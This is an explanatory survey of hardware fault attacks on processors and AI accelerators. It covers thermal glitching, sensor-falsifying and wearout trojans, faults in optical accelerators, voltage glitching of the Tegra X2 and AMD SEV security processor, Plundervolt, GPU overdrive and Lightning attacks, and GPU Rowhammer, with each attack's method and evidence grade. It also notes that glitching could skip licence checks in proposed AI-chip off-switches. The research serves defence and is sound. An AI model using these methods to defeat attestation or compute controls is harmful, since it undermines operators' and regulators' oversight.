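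AMD says that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof", and that the protection covers only certain kinds of attack. Nobody outside the company can test it yet. AMD expects to supply the first samples in the second half of 2027 and begin production in the first half of 2028.

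## Heat produced by software, false temperature readings and optical accelerators

Hot plates, lamps and lasers require physical access to the machine, but every program heats the chip it runs on. In *Software-based Thermal Glitching*, Andriesse and Roggel (2026), of Intel's INT31 security research team, asked whether a program could use this heat to make a processor calculate wrongly. Earlier attacks such as Plundervolt caused errors by lowering a processor's voltage through software, and Intel has since restricted the controls that allowed this. Heat might cause similar errors without those controls. One of the two methods they describe caused no errors, and the other was still being tested when the article appeared in January 2026. Intel does not appear to have published a result since.

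### Why heat slows some circuits and speeds up others

A processor needs a minimum voltage to work correctly at a given clock speed. Andriesse and Roggel show measurements from one platform at 3.5 gigahertz in which this minimum rose with temperature. Metal has higher resistance when it is warmer, so signals take longer to arrive. If part of the chip is hotter than the nearest sensor indicates, the supply voltage may be too low for that part.

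*Potential Thermal Security Risks* (Dadvar and Skadron, 2005) reported the same effect on a Pentium 4 desktop processor. At 31 °C, rounding errors appeared when the voltage was lowered to 1.23 volts. At 76 °C, errors appeared at 1.28 volts. The 45-degree rise therefore reduced the safety margin by 0.05 volts, or about 1.1 millivolts per degree. But the chip normally ran at about 1.57 volts, which left a margin of 0.29 volts at 76 °C. At the same rate, heat alone would have needed another 260 degrees to cause errors, and a separate circuit reset the chip at about 135 °C. Modern processors probably have a smaller margin because they constantly adjust their voltage to suit their speed and temperature.

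In many modern circuits, heat can have the opposite effect. A common approximation for a gate's delay is:

delay ∝ supply voltage / (mobility × (supply voltage − threshold voltage)²)

Mobility measures how easily charge moves through silicon. Heat lowers mobility, which slows a logic gate, but it also lowers the threshold voltage, which speeds the gate up. For example, if warming a chip by 50 degrees cuts mobility by 20% and the threshold from 0.3 to 0.25 volts, a gate with a 1-volt supply becomes 9% slower. With a 0.6-volt supply, it becomes 8% faster, because the change in threshold is large compared with the small difference between the supply and threshold voltages. The two effects cancel out at a supply of about 0.72 volts.

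Engineers call the second case inverse temperature dependence. According to Andriesse and Roggel, it can occur at low voltages in manufacturing processes below 90 nanometres, which include those used for all current data-centre accelerators. An attacker therefore can't rely on heating the whole chip as much as possible. The weak point might be a cold spot, or a long path between a hot area and a cold one.

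### A heat map and a generator of heat patterns

To find such weak points, the researchers needed a detailed map of the chip's temperature. Temperature sensors take up a fair amount of space, so a processor has relatively few. Chip designers decide where to place them using simulations and tests, but they can't simulate every combination of voltage, speed and temperature.

Intel's chips also contain many simpler probes for checking manufacturing variations. These can measure local voltage, which depends partly on temperature. The researchers used a thermoelectric device to bring a processor to a series of known temperatures and trained a machine-learning model to estimate the temperature from the probe readings. They then refitted the normal cooler and used the model to map the chip's temperature while it ran test programs.

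A second tool creates heat patterns that a researcher describes, such as a temperature in the floating-point unit that rises and falls smoothly once a second. The tool approximates the pattern by combining small programs whose heating effects are already known, and it can change the pattern in about a millisecond. Meanwhile, another program sends data across the heated area and checks whether any of the data changes. One path under test runs from the floating-point unit to a cache in the same core, which is a fairly long distance in Intel's Meteor Lake cores.

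### Millisecond spikes

In the first scenario, a core alternated between producing as much heat as possible and cooling briefly. Each heat spike lasted about a millisecond. The researchers tried to fit the spikes between sensor readings so that the control system wouldn't adjust the chip's voltage or speed.

This failed because the core took longer to cool than to heat up, so some heat was left over when the next spike began. A simple model shows how it accumulates. If each spike adds D degrees, and a fraction r of the excess heat remains when the next one starts, the leftover heat settles at:

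D × r / (1 − r)

With spikes of 10 degrees, the leftover heat levels off at about 7 degrees when r = 0.4 and at 40 degrees when r = 0.8. In the experiment, the sensors registered the rising average temperature and the control system responded. Smaller spikes left less heat behind but had too little effect on the signals. Andriesse and Roggel caused no errors and concluded that a physical trade-off appears to rule out this type of attack. The attack belongs in the grade *tried without success*.

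Even if a heat spike did cause errors, they would be hard to time. A 3.5-gigahertz core runs 3.5 million clock cycles in a millisecond, and disturbing one particular step, such as the comparison that decides whether a signature is valid, may require an error in exactly one of them. The heat would also have to be precisely controlled. For a one-millisecond spike to cause one error on average, the chance of an error in each cycle must be about one in 3.5 million. At one in 1,000, the spike would cause 3,500 errors and probably crash the machine.

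Heating's lack of precision may help explain why Liu and colleagues list voltage, clock, laser and electromagnetic methods, but not heating, among the most common kinds of fault injection. Some targets don't require precision, such as the RSA calculation in the hot-plate attack, which needed only one error anywhere in half of the calculation.

### A temperature difference combined with sudden power draw

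The second scenario adds a much faster disturbance, dips in the supply voltage. A program keeps one part of the chip hotter than another, which delays or distorts signals travelling between them, and also switches rapidly between light and heavy work. Each sudden increase in power draw makes the voltage dip, which might make an already slow signal arrive too late before the control system can respond. Because a voltage dip can be far shorter than a heat spike, this method might also make errors easier to time.

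Andriesse and Roggel were testing the idea on several generations of processor. Intel's power specialists were helping them use programs designed to cause the most extreme jumps in power draw. If the method works, heat will be only part of the cause, since the method also requires voltage dips. It would still be a serious weakness, because an ordinary program could cause errors without access to any voltage control. The method has no evidence grade because there is no result yet.

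An attack on FPGAs has already produced both heat and low voltage. *HeatSense* (Hasanzadeh, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) describes RAM-Jam, in which a malicious circuit abuses the chip's memory blocks to create brief short circuits. The supply voltage drops, the chip heats up, and signals elsewhere on it arrive too late. The paper doesn't separate the effect of the heat from that of the voltage drop, but the drop probably matters more because it acts immediately.

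Nobody appears to have published a test like Intel's on a GPU. A large GPU may be more prone to sudden voltage dips than a laptop processor because its thousands of arithmetic units can start or stop work together. But an outside attacker wouldn't have the temperature maps or design knowledge that Intel had. The attacker's program would also have to run on the same GPU as the victim's, and many cloud customers rent a whole GPU.

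### MATTER: sending false temperatures to the thermal manager

Attackers could also target the control system that blocked the millisecond spikes. Dadvar and Skadron used software to turn off the Pentium 4's fans and then ran a demanding program. The chip cut its performance by about half to limit the heat. When they disabled this slowdown too, the chip overheated and reset after about five minutes instead of 40. Most of these steps required administrator rights, though one popular fan-control driver let ordinary users trigger the reset. The researchers found no way to disable the reset circuit, and they argued that every processor should have one that software can't turn off.

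In *MATTER*, Elahi, Elshamy and colleagues (2024) designed a trojan that interferes with thermal protection from inside the chip. In their design, one circuit finds the highest temperature among the sensor readings and passes it to another circuit, which sets the chip's voltage and speed. The trojan changes the value between the two circuits. It doesn't alter the sensors, so defences that look for faulty sensors would not detect it.

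At moderate temperatures, the trojan usually makes the temperature reading slightly too high. When the real temperature passes the critical limit, it makes the reading too low, so the chip appears to be just below the limit. The two errors partly cancel, which keeps the average close to normal. In simulated chips with 4 to 48 cores, the trojan changed the average temperature by no more than one degree.

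In one example, the limit was 80 °C and the real temperature reached 81.9 °C, but the trojan lowered the reading to 79.8 °C. The chip therefore kept running at 4 gigahertz instead of slowing to 1 gigahertz.

The paper's best-known number, 73%, is the drop in the thermal manager's effectiveness, judged by how often and for how long it slowed the chip to protect it. The chip ran faster under attack, but the paper states in its conclusion that the attack degrades performance by up to 73%, and Hasanzadeh and colleagues repeat the figure as a loss of system performance.

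The real harm is extra power use and heat. For about 22% of the running time, the simulated chip drew 12 to 14 watts more than it did without the trojan. Sustained heat shortens a chip's life and can lead to thermal runaway, in which hot transistors leak more current and the leakage produces more heat. A chip's temperature is stable if a small rise increases the heat removed by the cooler more than the heat produced by the chip. Elahi and colleagues calculated that, under attack, this condition failed above a certain temperature, so the chip would keep getting hotter.

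The attack is graded *simulated*. The paper is about phones, but the researchers modelled an Intel server processor with 45-nanometre transistors, and an extra 12 watts is more than most phone chips can sustain in total. They measured temperature, speed and power, but did not check whether the overheated chip would make calculation errors.

An attacker heating a data-centre GPU with a hot plate would need false temperature readings to stop the chip from slowing down, and a trojan like MATTER could supply them. The attacker would also have to defeat any separate emergency shutdown. An operator might discover the trojan in ordinary logs. Because the sensors still work, the logs would show the chip running at full speed at temperatures that should have slowed it.

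### HeatSense: looking for false readings in many-core chips

Hasanzadeh and colleagues simulated two trojans that alter temperature sensor readings in chips with many cores, which exchange data through a network of small routers. One trojan first makes the readings too low and later too high by the same amount, and the other does the reverse. Falsely low readings can delay cooling, while falsely high readings can slow the chip unnecessarily.

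The main purpose of the work was to build a detector small enough to fit in every router. The detector monitors three measurements, including the router's temperature and congestion, and treats one as abnormal if it differs from its recent average by more than a fixed fraction of that average. With a fraction of 1/64 and an average of 80 °C, the limit is 1.25 degrees, similar to the changes that MATTER makes. The fractions are powers of two so that the chip can divide by shifting bits.

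The router closes four of its six ports if one measurement is abnormal, five if two are, and all six if all three are. In simulation, this reduced the most severe temperature swings from 3.0 to 1.9 degrees.

The detector classified up to 82% of cases correctly, compared with about 91% for the best machine-learning model, which needs much more circuitry. With the best measurements and limits, it caught more than 95% of the abnormal events. But only 24% to 79% of its alarms were correct, depending on the settings. At the lower end, about three in four alarms would close ports on a healthy router. An attacker might therefore be able to disrupt the chip just by setting off the detector.

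### Making circuits wear out early

Heat can also damage a chip gradually. A transistor's threshold voltage rises over years of use, which slows its gate, and high temperatures speed this up. *Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores* (2025) describes attacks that age chosen circuits in a processor core until signals arrive too late and registers store out-of-date values.

The trojan in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* ages an accelerator's arithmetic units without heating them. A full adder, a circuit that adds three bits, gives the right result whichever input each bit arrives on. But the order of the bits affects how long each transistor spends switched on, and one of the two main types of transistor ages mostly while it is on. The attacker rewires adders, without adding any gates, so that transistors on the multiplier's slowest paths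 age faster.

The researchers simulated the circuits in a 22-nanometre process. In one common type of eight-bit multiplier, four years of use made the slowest path 29% slower than normal ageing would. In a faster design, the difference was 48%. They assumed the manufacturer had left enough spare time in each clock cycle for four years of normal ageing, so errors began only when the extra delay had used up that time.

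Rewiring every adder in the first multiplier made 16% of all possible input pairs give late results after four years. Rewiring only the slowest path did this for 3% of pairs, but still reduced an image classifier's accuracy by 40%. Neural networks tolerate small random mistakes, but these errors were probably large, because the slowest signals in a multiplier usually determine the highest digits of the result.

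The largest loss for any network was 64%. The only transformer tested, a small language model called BERT, lost far less. But it only had to sort sentences into two classes, and the paper predicts larger losses on harder language tasks.

All of these results are simulated. The eight-bit multiplier is relevant to real accelerators because bfloat16, a common number format, also requires multiplying eight-bit values. But the attacker can't choose when the errors start or what effects they have. An operator who noticed the errors could replace the chip or run it at a lower clock speed, which would give the slow signals more time. Many operators might replace their accelerators before the damage became serious.

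The paper considers heating as an alternative way to age a chip and argues that monitoring would probably expose it. An earlier trojan used the heat that very small transistors produce themselves. According to the paper, this approach would be hard to control in complex circuits because the chip's power management interferes.

### Optical accelerators

Some experimental accelerators do their multiplications with light. Heat can change their results directly, without causing a timing error. One common design uses interferometers, each of which splits a beam of light between two paths, slightly delays the light in one and recombines the two. The delay determines how much light leaves through each of two outputs. A grid of interferometers can multiply a list of numbers by a matrix whose weights are set by the delays. Light travels more slowly through warm silicon, so many chips adjust the delays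 with tiny heaters.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose an interferometer should send all its light to one output, but someone heats a 100-micrometre stretch of one path. If the light has a wavelength of 1.55 micrometres and silicon's refractive index rises by 0.00018 per degree, the share of light that leaves through the wrong output is:

| Extra heat | Light at the wrong output |
|---|---|
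| 5 °C | 3% |
| 10 °C | 13% |
| 20 °C | 44% |
| 43 °C | 100% |

In an optical accelerator, every extra degree changes the result a little, whereas an electronic chip gives exactly the right answer until a signal arrives too late. In *SecONN*, Nishida, Midoh and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this effect on a real photonic switch, using the on-chip heater to move the light completely from one output to the other. They suggested, but did not test, that an attacker without control of the heater might warm the same spot with a laser. The switch experiment is graded *shown on other hardware*; it used a single switch, not a working accelerator.

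They then simulated an optical accelerator that recognised handwritten digits with 97.8% accuracy. One fault in a random place reduced accuracy to 93.8% on average. A fault in the worst place reduced it to 2.5%, below the 10% expected from guessing. An attacker who wants to do serious damage with one fault therefore has to find a sensitive place.

Heat's slowness is much less of a problem for the attacker here, because a spot that stays warm affects every pass through the optical circuit. The simulated chip could multiply by only a 16-by-16 block of weights at a time, so it needed 945 passes through the same circuit to classify one picture.

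To detect such faults, Nishida and colleagues trained the network so that the first and second halves of its outputs had roughly equal sums. A large difference raises an alarm. They also sent light of two other wavelengths through the chip at the same time, because a fault that leaves the sums balanced at one wavelength may unbalance them at another. The check caught an average of 86.6% of the wrong answers caused by faults when using one wavelength, and 88.7% when using three. It didn't reduce the network's accuracy, but the researchers set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of undisturbed pictures would also trigger it. *PrometheusFree* (Nishida, Midoh and colleagues, 2026), presented at a chip-design conference in January, is about detecting faults that an attacker causes with a laser.

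*SafeLight* (Afifi, Thakkar and Pasricha, 2024) studies a different optical design, which uses microrings, tiny loops that each respond to a particular wavelength. Heating a ring changes that wavelength. In the paper's analysis, trojans that interfered with 10% of the rings reduced the accuracy of image networks by between 7.49% and 80.46%. This range doesn't isolate the effect of heat, because a trojan could also disturb a ring through its control signals. The paper reports that its best countermeasures recovered the lost accuracy. Even without an attacker, variations in manufacture and temperature can reduce the accuracy of optical chips by up to 70%, according to earlier findings cited in *Integrated Photonic AI Accelerators under Hardware Security Attacks* (2023).

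These attacks have little relevance to today's data centres, which use light to carry data between machines but calculate with electronic accelerators. Nishida and colleagues note that several start-ups have released photonic accelerators, but expect to see them in mid-range servers close to users. Optical components are several orders of magnitude larger than transistors, which limits how many fit on a chip. One commercial design, Lightmatter's Mars, handles a 64-by-64 block of weights at a time. It would need 65,536 passes to process a single 16,384-by-16,384 matrix from a very large language model.

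## Voltage glitches against boot firmware and GPU arithmetic

A brief drop in the supply voltage can disturb one chosen step of a program, which heat acts too slowly to do. In 2021, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin published two attacks using such drops. One gave them control of the first processor to start in an NVIDIA chip for cars and other machines. The other gave them control of the security processor in AMD's server chips, with about $42 of equipment.

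### How a glitch skips an instruction

A processor fetches each instruction from memory as a pattern of bits, decodes it, carries out the operation and stores the result. When the voltage drops, signals arrive late and any of these stages can fail. If some of the instruction's bits are wrong, the processor carries out a different instruction, which may have no useful effect. If the result arrives too late, the register keeps its old value. In both cases, the program may continue as if the processor had skipped the instruction. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) lists skipped instructions among the effects of voltage glitches, along with corrupted data and bypassed security mechanisms.

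Secure boot contains an instruction that is well worth skipping. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, give an example of a signature check that works roughly like this:

1. Check the firmware's signature. Store 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not.
2. If the stored value is 0, jump to the error routine.
3. Start the firmware.

If the firmware is forged, the first step correctly stores 0. But if a glitch makes the processor skip the jump in the second step, the processor continues to the third and starts the forged firmware, so the attacker doesn't have to break the cryptography.

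The check is also a convenient target because it comes at nearly the same moment after every restart, and an attacker who fails can reset the chip and try again. A single success gives the attacker control of whatever the chip runs next. The code for the first check is in read-only memory, so the manufacturer usually can't correct it after the chip leaves the factory.

Since attempts are cheap, a glitch doesn't have to work often:

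average wait = 1 / (attempts per second × chance of success per attempt)

A glitch that works 1% of the time and can be tried 100 times a second succeeds about once a second. One that works 10% of the time but can be tried only three times a second takes more than three times as long to succeed.

Attackers can lower the voltage by briefly short-circuiting the supply line through a transistor or by sending commands to the voltage regulator. Smart-card makers began to defend against such attacks around 2000, but makers of larger chips were slower. Bittner and colleagues point to the Nintendo Switch, a games console with NVIDIA's Tegra X1 chip. Several groups of hackers used voltage glitches to read the Switch's protected boot code or to skip its signature checks.

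### A hidden bootloader in the Tegra X2

The Tegra X2, which followed the X1 in 2016, is an embedded chip that combines several processors with a small GPU. Bittner and colleagues report that Tesla used it in its Autopilot system and Mercedes-Benz in its infotainment system. The same chip is in the Jetson TX2, the small computer used in the thermal covert channel experiment.

The chip's read-only memory contains a bootloader that NVIDIA uses for testing. It accepts a program through a serial port, checks it for transmission errors but doesn't require a signature, and runs it with the highest privileges. The boot code starts this bootloader only if a set of fuses, tiny one-time switches, identifies the chip as a test chip. In a finished product they don't, so the boot code skips the bootloader. The researchers only had to make the processor take one wrong branch at this check.

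They needed physical access and some soldering, but their equipment was cheap and easy to buy. They worked on a development module, which let them run their own code at a later stage of the boot process and practise on a copy of the fuse check before attacking the real one. They also used leaked boot code for the Tegra X1 that someone had posted online.

Finding the right moment for the glitch was the slow part. Trying every moment in early boot would have taken about 8.5 days per pass. The researchers worked out that the fuse check came before a signal they could observe from outside, which cut each pass to about eight minutes. After roughly eight hours, two glitches had worked. Once they concentrated on similar timings, the attack took less than ten seconds, usually less than two.

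The program they loaded copied the protected boot code and a set of keys out of the chip. They used these to decrypt the next stage of NVIDIA's firmware. An attacker could then decrypt the firmware that a car maker or another customer had added. The read-only memory also appears to hold up to 63 keys, one for each device maker, which protect the secrets that each maker programs into chips at factories it doesn't trust. NVIDIA can't change these keys in chips it has already sold.

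The attacker loses control when the chip restarts, but a small implant on the circuit board could repeat the glitch every time. A company had already sold such an implant for the Nintendo Switch.

NVIDIA reproduced the attack, confirmed that the X2 and earlier Tegra chips were vulnerable, and said that all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. For existing products, it suggested covering the supply lines with tough epoxy or metal shields, and building capacitors into the circuit board to smooth the voltage. Bittner and colleagues replied that a determined attacker could move the chip to a different board. The leaked code showed that NVIDIA had added software defences to a revised version of the older X1 but not to the X2. The attack is graded *shown on other hardware*.

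### The security processor in AMD's server chips

In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) attacked AMD's Epyc server processors, which can encrypt the memory of each virtual machine, a software-defined computer that a cloud customer rents. This feature, called Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), is meant to protect the customer's data even from the cloud company's administrators. A small security processor inside the chip manages the encryption keys and signs attestations.

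When the server starts, the security processor loads one of AMD's public keys from an ordinary flash memory chip on the motherboard. It checks that the key is genuine by comparing the key's hash, a short digital fingerprint, with a copy in its read-only memory. The researchers replaced AMD's key with their own and signed their own firmware with it. They then lowered the voltage during the comparison by sending commands to the regulator. If the processor wrongly accepted the key, their firmware then passed the normal signature check.

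The researchers used a $30 microcontroller small enough to fit inside a server and a $12 device for rewriting the flash memory. Preparing a server took less than four hours. For each processor, the first success came within six hours of automatic searching. The table shows the results after the researchers tuned the glitches. Each attempt took about 3.1 seconds because the server had to reset.

| Generation | Successes | Attempts | Success rate | Average wait implied by the rate |
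|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zen 1 | 36 | 18,309 | 0.197% | 27 minutes |
| Zen 2 | 6 | 3,467 | 0.173% | 30 minutes |
| Zen 3 | 6 | 4,653 | 0.129% | 41 minutes |

The paper reports average waits for a successful glitch of 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3, but doesn't explain the difference. It also reports that successes were unevenly spread over time, so these averages don't predict how long a particular attack would take.

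The researchers extracted the secrets from which each chip derives its attestation keys. On older versions of SEV, this key never changes and AMD can't revoke it. A newer version, SEV-SNP, ties the key to the version of the firmware, so that an update makes a stolen key useless. It does this with a chain of hashes. The real scheme combines eight version numbers, but with a single number v between 0 and 255 it works like this:

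secret for version v = the chip's original secret, hashed 255 − v times

Version 7 therefore takes 248 hashes and version 8 takes 247. Anyone with the secret for version 8 can hash it once more to get the secret for version 7, but in practice nobody can reverse the hash to get from version 7 to version 8. So stealing the secret from old firmware doesn't reveal the key for new firmware.

The glitch defeated this protection because the version number is part of the signed firmware, and the researchers could now sign any firmware they liked. They labelled theirs as version 255, and the boot code gave it the secret at the top of the chain. From that secret they could calculate the Zen 3 chip's keys for every combination of firmware versions. As proof, they published valid signatures of the paper's title.

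Hardware protection stopped the researchers from reading one key, the root key that protects Zen 3's encrypted firmware. However, their program could make the chip use the key, which was enough to decrypt the firmware.

### What an attacker could do with the AMD attack

Someone who controls the security processor can replace the SEV firmware. The firmware has a debugging command that decrypts a virtual machine's memory, but normally only if the customer has allowed it. Buhren and Krachenfels removed this restriction on a Zen 2 server. The customer's attestation check would still succeed after the change. The attacker needs physical access to the server that runs the virtual machine, or a way to move the virtual machine to a server prepared in advance.

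Stolen attestation keys are more dangerous because attackers can use them remotely. An attacker could buy one Epyc processor, extract its keys in a private laboratory and use them to sign false attestations. A cloud administrator could then get a customer's system to trust malicious software that helps to move virtual machines between servers. This software could decrypt the customer's memory. With older versions of SEV, the stolen key must come from the same generation of processor as the target. A later section covers forging attestations by tampering with memory traffic.

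AMD acknowledged the findings but declined to give an official statement. Buhren and Krachenfels concluded that customers could no longer rely on SEV's attestation on any of the three generations. The glitch attack is graded *shown on data-centre hardware*, although the target was a server's main processor, not an accelerator.

It still matters for accelerators, because the confidential computing mode of NVIDIA's H100 works only with an encrypted virtual machine on the host processor. Gu, Valdez and colleagues point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) that anyone who compromises this virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. An attacker could therefore read data on its way to an H100 without touching the GPU. But Buhren and Krachenfels tested only processors up to Zen 3, and the server that Gu and colleagues studied had newer Epyc chips, so the 2021 results don't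 show whether the same glitch works on those.

### Plundervolt and the locks that followed

Attackers don't need to solder anything if software can change the voltage. *Plundervolt*, published in 2019, used this method against Intel processors, including the Core series. It targeted SGX, a feature that runs part of a program in an enclave, a protected area that even the operating system can't read. Changing the voltage requires administrator rights, and an administrator can already read nearly everything else on the machine, so the attack is useful mainly against enclaves.

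The researchers lowered the voltage while an enclave was running, which made it calculate wrongly. They recovered keys for AES, a standard encryption method, by analysing the faulty results. They could also create memory errors in enclave code that had no bugs. For example, if a multiplication produces the wrong memory address, a correct program may write secret data outside the enclave. *V0LTpwn*, by Kenjar, Frassetto and colleagues, describes another software-based attack on x86 processors (the family that includes Intel's and AMD's).

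Intel responded with a setting in the computer's startup firmware that can disable the voltage interface, as Wang and Oswald (2024) explain in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*. An update to the processor's internal code also adds the state of this setting to the enclave's attestation, so a customer can refuse to send data to a machine on which the interface is still active.

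The lock doesn't protect against someone with physical access. In an attack called VoltPillager, researchers connected wires to the link between an Intel processor and its voltage regulator and sent the regulator their own commands. Buhren and Krachenfels based their equipment on this attack. They agree with its inventors that adding cryptographic authentication to the link wouldn't solve the problem, because an attacker could replace the regulator or disturb its output.

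### Overdrive attacks on GPUs

Software can adjust a GPU's voltage and clock speed too. Sabbagh, Fei and Kaeli exploited these controls in an attack they called "overdrive", which they introduced in 2020 and developed further in *Overdrive Fault Attacks on GPUs* (2021). According to Wang and Oswald, the 2020 version was the first non-invasive fault attack on a GPU. While the GPU was running the victim's program, a program on the host processor set the GPU's voltage and clock speed to a combination outside its specification. The attacker needs write access to the GPU's control registers, which normally requires administrator rights on the host. A customer who can only submit work to the GPU wouldn't have this access.

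The first version caused errors at random moments. The researchers used the faulty results to attack AES encryption on the GPU, but they relied on an AES program adapted for the experiment. The later version had more precise timing and made an image classifier give wrong answers.

In *Lightning*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2021) measured how much the timing matters on three consumer NVIDIA GPUs, the GeForce MX230, GTX 1050 and GTX 1650. In their scenario, the attacker controls the host's GPU driver but can't read the memory of the victim's virtual machine. Through the driver, the attacker can combine a high clock speed with a voltage too low for that speed, which can cause errors even when both values are within their permitted ranges.

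As expected, random errors did little harm. The researchers therefore searched for the intermediate values whose corruption would do the most damage. They took a value in the network, flipped each of its bits in turn and calculated how much the loss, a measure of the network's error, increased:

sensitivity = average over all bits of (loss with the bit flipped − normal loss)

The researchers used an average because a voltage glitch can't select a particular bit. They then aimed up to ten faults at the most sensitive values. A second program adjusted the glitches by trying variations and keeping the best. The table shows the results on the GTX 1650.

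| Network and pictures | Normal accuracy | Points lost, random faults | Points lost, aimed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 98.2% | 4.2 | 78.3 |
| AlexNet, handwritten digits | 98.7% | 1.9 | 72.4 |
| ResNet-18, small colour photographs | 97.6% | 3.5 | 66.5 |
| MobileNet, faces | 98.8% | 6.8 | 72.7 |

The last column shows results for faults chosen separately for each picture. An attacker who doesn't know which picture is coming can choose one set of faults for the whole network. This was nearly as effective, lowering accuracy by an average of 61.3 points across all three GPUs, compared with 67.7 for faults chosen per picture. The researchers also tried to make LeNet-5 misclassify one digit as another of their choice, and succeeded 67.9% of the time.

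These numbers are for an attacker who knows a great deal about the victim. Calculating the sensitivities requires the network's weights, and finding the right moment requires running the network on the same type of GPU. The attacker in this scenario can't read the victim's model, so they would need a copy from somewhere else, such as a public model that the victim had downloaded. The researchers had no real cloud system to attack, so they imitated one with software containers on ordinary PCs.

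Both overdrive and Lightning are graded *shown on other hardware*. An attacker would probably find it harder to time the faults on a data-centre GPU running a language model, because the GPU processes many users' requests together and the mix keeps changing. The attacker might also have less control over the faults than Lightning assumes. Lightning's search is based on flipping single bits, but errors in an overclocked NVIDIA GPU have tended to invert all eight bits of a byte at once, and heat made those errors more frequent.

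The step that turns scores into an answer may be an easier target than the arithmetic. In *Precision Strike*, Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) used one clock glitch on an FPGA running an image classifier. They timed it to hit the final operation, which picks the class with the highest score, and made the classifier choose the class they wanted. Like the jump in secure boot, this operation is a single decision with no later step to correct it.

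### Hopper, Blackwell, TPUs and later accelerators

One search of the preprint server arXiv for papers from June 2025 onwards found no voltage-glitch attack on Hopper, Blackwell or later NVIDIA GPUs, on TPUs or on comparable accelerators. It didn't cover news reports, conference talks or company websites. In their survey of earlier research, Wang and Oswald were unsure whether changing an H100's voltage would seriously affect the programs it runs. They suggested that an attacker who had already taken over the virtual machine might change the voltage through NVIDIA's driver, and that someone with physical access might send commands to the voltage regulator on the GPU's circuit board.

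Little is public about how well these chips would resist such attacks. NVIDIA has patented a circuit that can detect glitches by having parts of a chip with separate power supplies monitor one another's voltage. A patent doesn't show which products contain the circuit, and NVIDIA's statement about countermeasures in newer chips covered only the Tegra family. Bittner and colleagues think the circuit is promising but warn that it might miss some shapes of glitch. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (Shepherd, Markantonakis and colleagues, 2021) reports that Apple is more open about its Secure Enclave, a security processor in its phones and other devices, which has circuits that monitor voltage and clock speed to prevent fault injection.

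What researchers know about the H100's boot process suggests that a glitch attack would be harder than on AMD's chips. Gu and colleagues found that two separate parts can check the firmware of the GPU's first security processor. One is the processor's own read-only boot code, and the other is an additional security chip, which not every board has. If an attacker had to defeat both checks in the same attempt, and each glitch worked as often as it did on AMD's Zen 3 chip, the chance of success would be

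0.00129 × 0.00129 ≈ 0.0000017

At 3.1 seconds per attempt, the average wait would rise from 41 minutes to about three weeks. This estimate assumes that the two glitches succeed independently and that the attacker can't defeat the checks one at a time. An attacker who found a way around the additional chip would face only one check.

The complexity of modern chips is another obstacle, because high clock speeds, multiple cores and overlapping instructions make it difficult to place a fault precisely, as Shepherd and colleagues explain. A large GPU also draws hundreds of amperes, and the capacitors that steady its supply voltage would resist a sudden drop. But these obstacles may be smaller for the security processor, which is a simpler target. The attack on AMD's server chips, which are also complex, succeeded because the security processor had a separate supply from the main cores.

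It is unclear whether NVIDIA's confidential computing mode is supposed to withstand voltage glitches. Its threat model excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" such as probing inside the GPU's package, but lowering the voltage from the circuit board is much easier.

If such an attack worked, the most valuable target would probably be the GPU's identity key, which only one of its security processors can access. An attacker who ran their own firmware on that processor might be able to sign false attestations, as Buhren and Krachenfels did with AMD's keys. NVIDIA would have a better remedy than AMD had for its older keys, because customers' software checks with an online NVIDIA service that a GPU's certificates are still valid. NVIDIA could revoke a compromised GPU's certificate, but only after learning which GPU was compromised.

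Glitches could matter even more for controls on who may use AI chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes circuits that would stop an accelerator from working without a valid licence, and it lists voltage and laser glitching as ways to skip the licence check. The attacker here might be the chip's owner, who could practise on all the chips they had bought for as long as they liked.

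## Flipping bits in GPU memory: Rowhammer from 2025 to 2026

The voltage attacks on GPUs require administrator rights or access to the circuit board, but Rowhammer requires only the ability to run programs on the GPU. It flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring rows. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on an NVIDIA GPU with its own memory chips, flipping eight bits in an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of GDDR6. By August 2026, a team from the same university had flipped tens of thousands of bits and had taken over the host computer with ECC switched on.

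### Leaking cells and neighbouring rows

DRAM, the memory in which GPUs and servers keep most of their data, stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every row of cells at regular intervals by reading and rewriting it. GDDR6 refreshes every row within 32 milliseconds.

To read a value, the memory opens the whole row that contains it. This slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows, whose cells then lose charge a little faster. The loss is normally harmless, but if a program opens the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to change its value. The next refresh then rewrites the wrong value at full strength.

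In the GPUHammer tests, a flip took about 12,000 openings, or one opening every 2.7 microseconds for the full 32 milliseconds. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, cites about 139,000 openings for DDR3, an older kind of main memory, and 10,000 for its successor, DDR4. Newer memory is more vulnerable because its cells are smaller and closer together.

Manufacturers responded with a defence called target row refresh. The memory chip keeps a short list of rows that programs open often and refreshes their neighbours early. Because the list is short, an attacker can fill it by opening many decoy rows, which keeps the rows used in the attack off the list.

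Opening decoy rows takes time, and each GPU memory request takes about 300 nanoseconds, roughly five times as long as on a CPU. Hu and colleagues calculate that a single thread that also opens enough decoys could open the important row fewer than 6,000 times between refreshes, about half the number needed to flip a bit. GPUHammer made up the difference by running many threads in parallel, as GPUs are designed to do.

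### What ECC can repair

The usual kind of ECC corrects one flipped bit in a block of data and detects two, but three can mislead it. A toy version with the same abilities stores every bit four times, as 0000 or 1111:

| Flips in 0000 | Memory contains | What the ECC does |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | Restores 0000, the closest valid pattern |
| Two | 0011 | Reports an error, because both valid patterns are equally close |
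| Three | 0111 | Changes it to 1111, the closest valid pattern but the wrong one |

With three flips, the ECC flips a fourth bit and records a successful correction. The result is silent data corruption.

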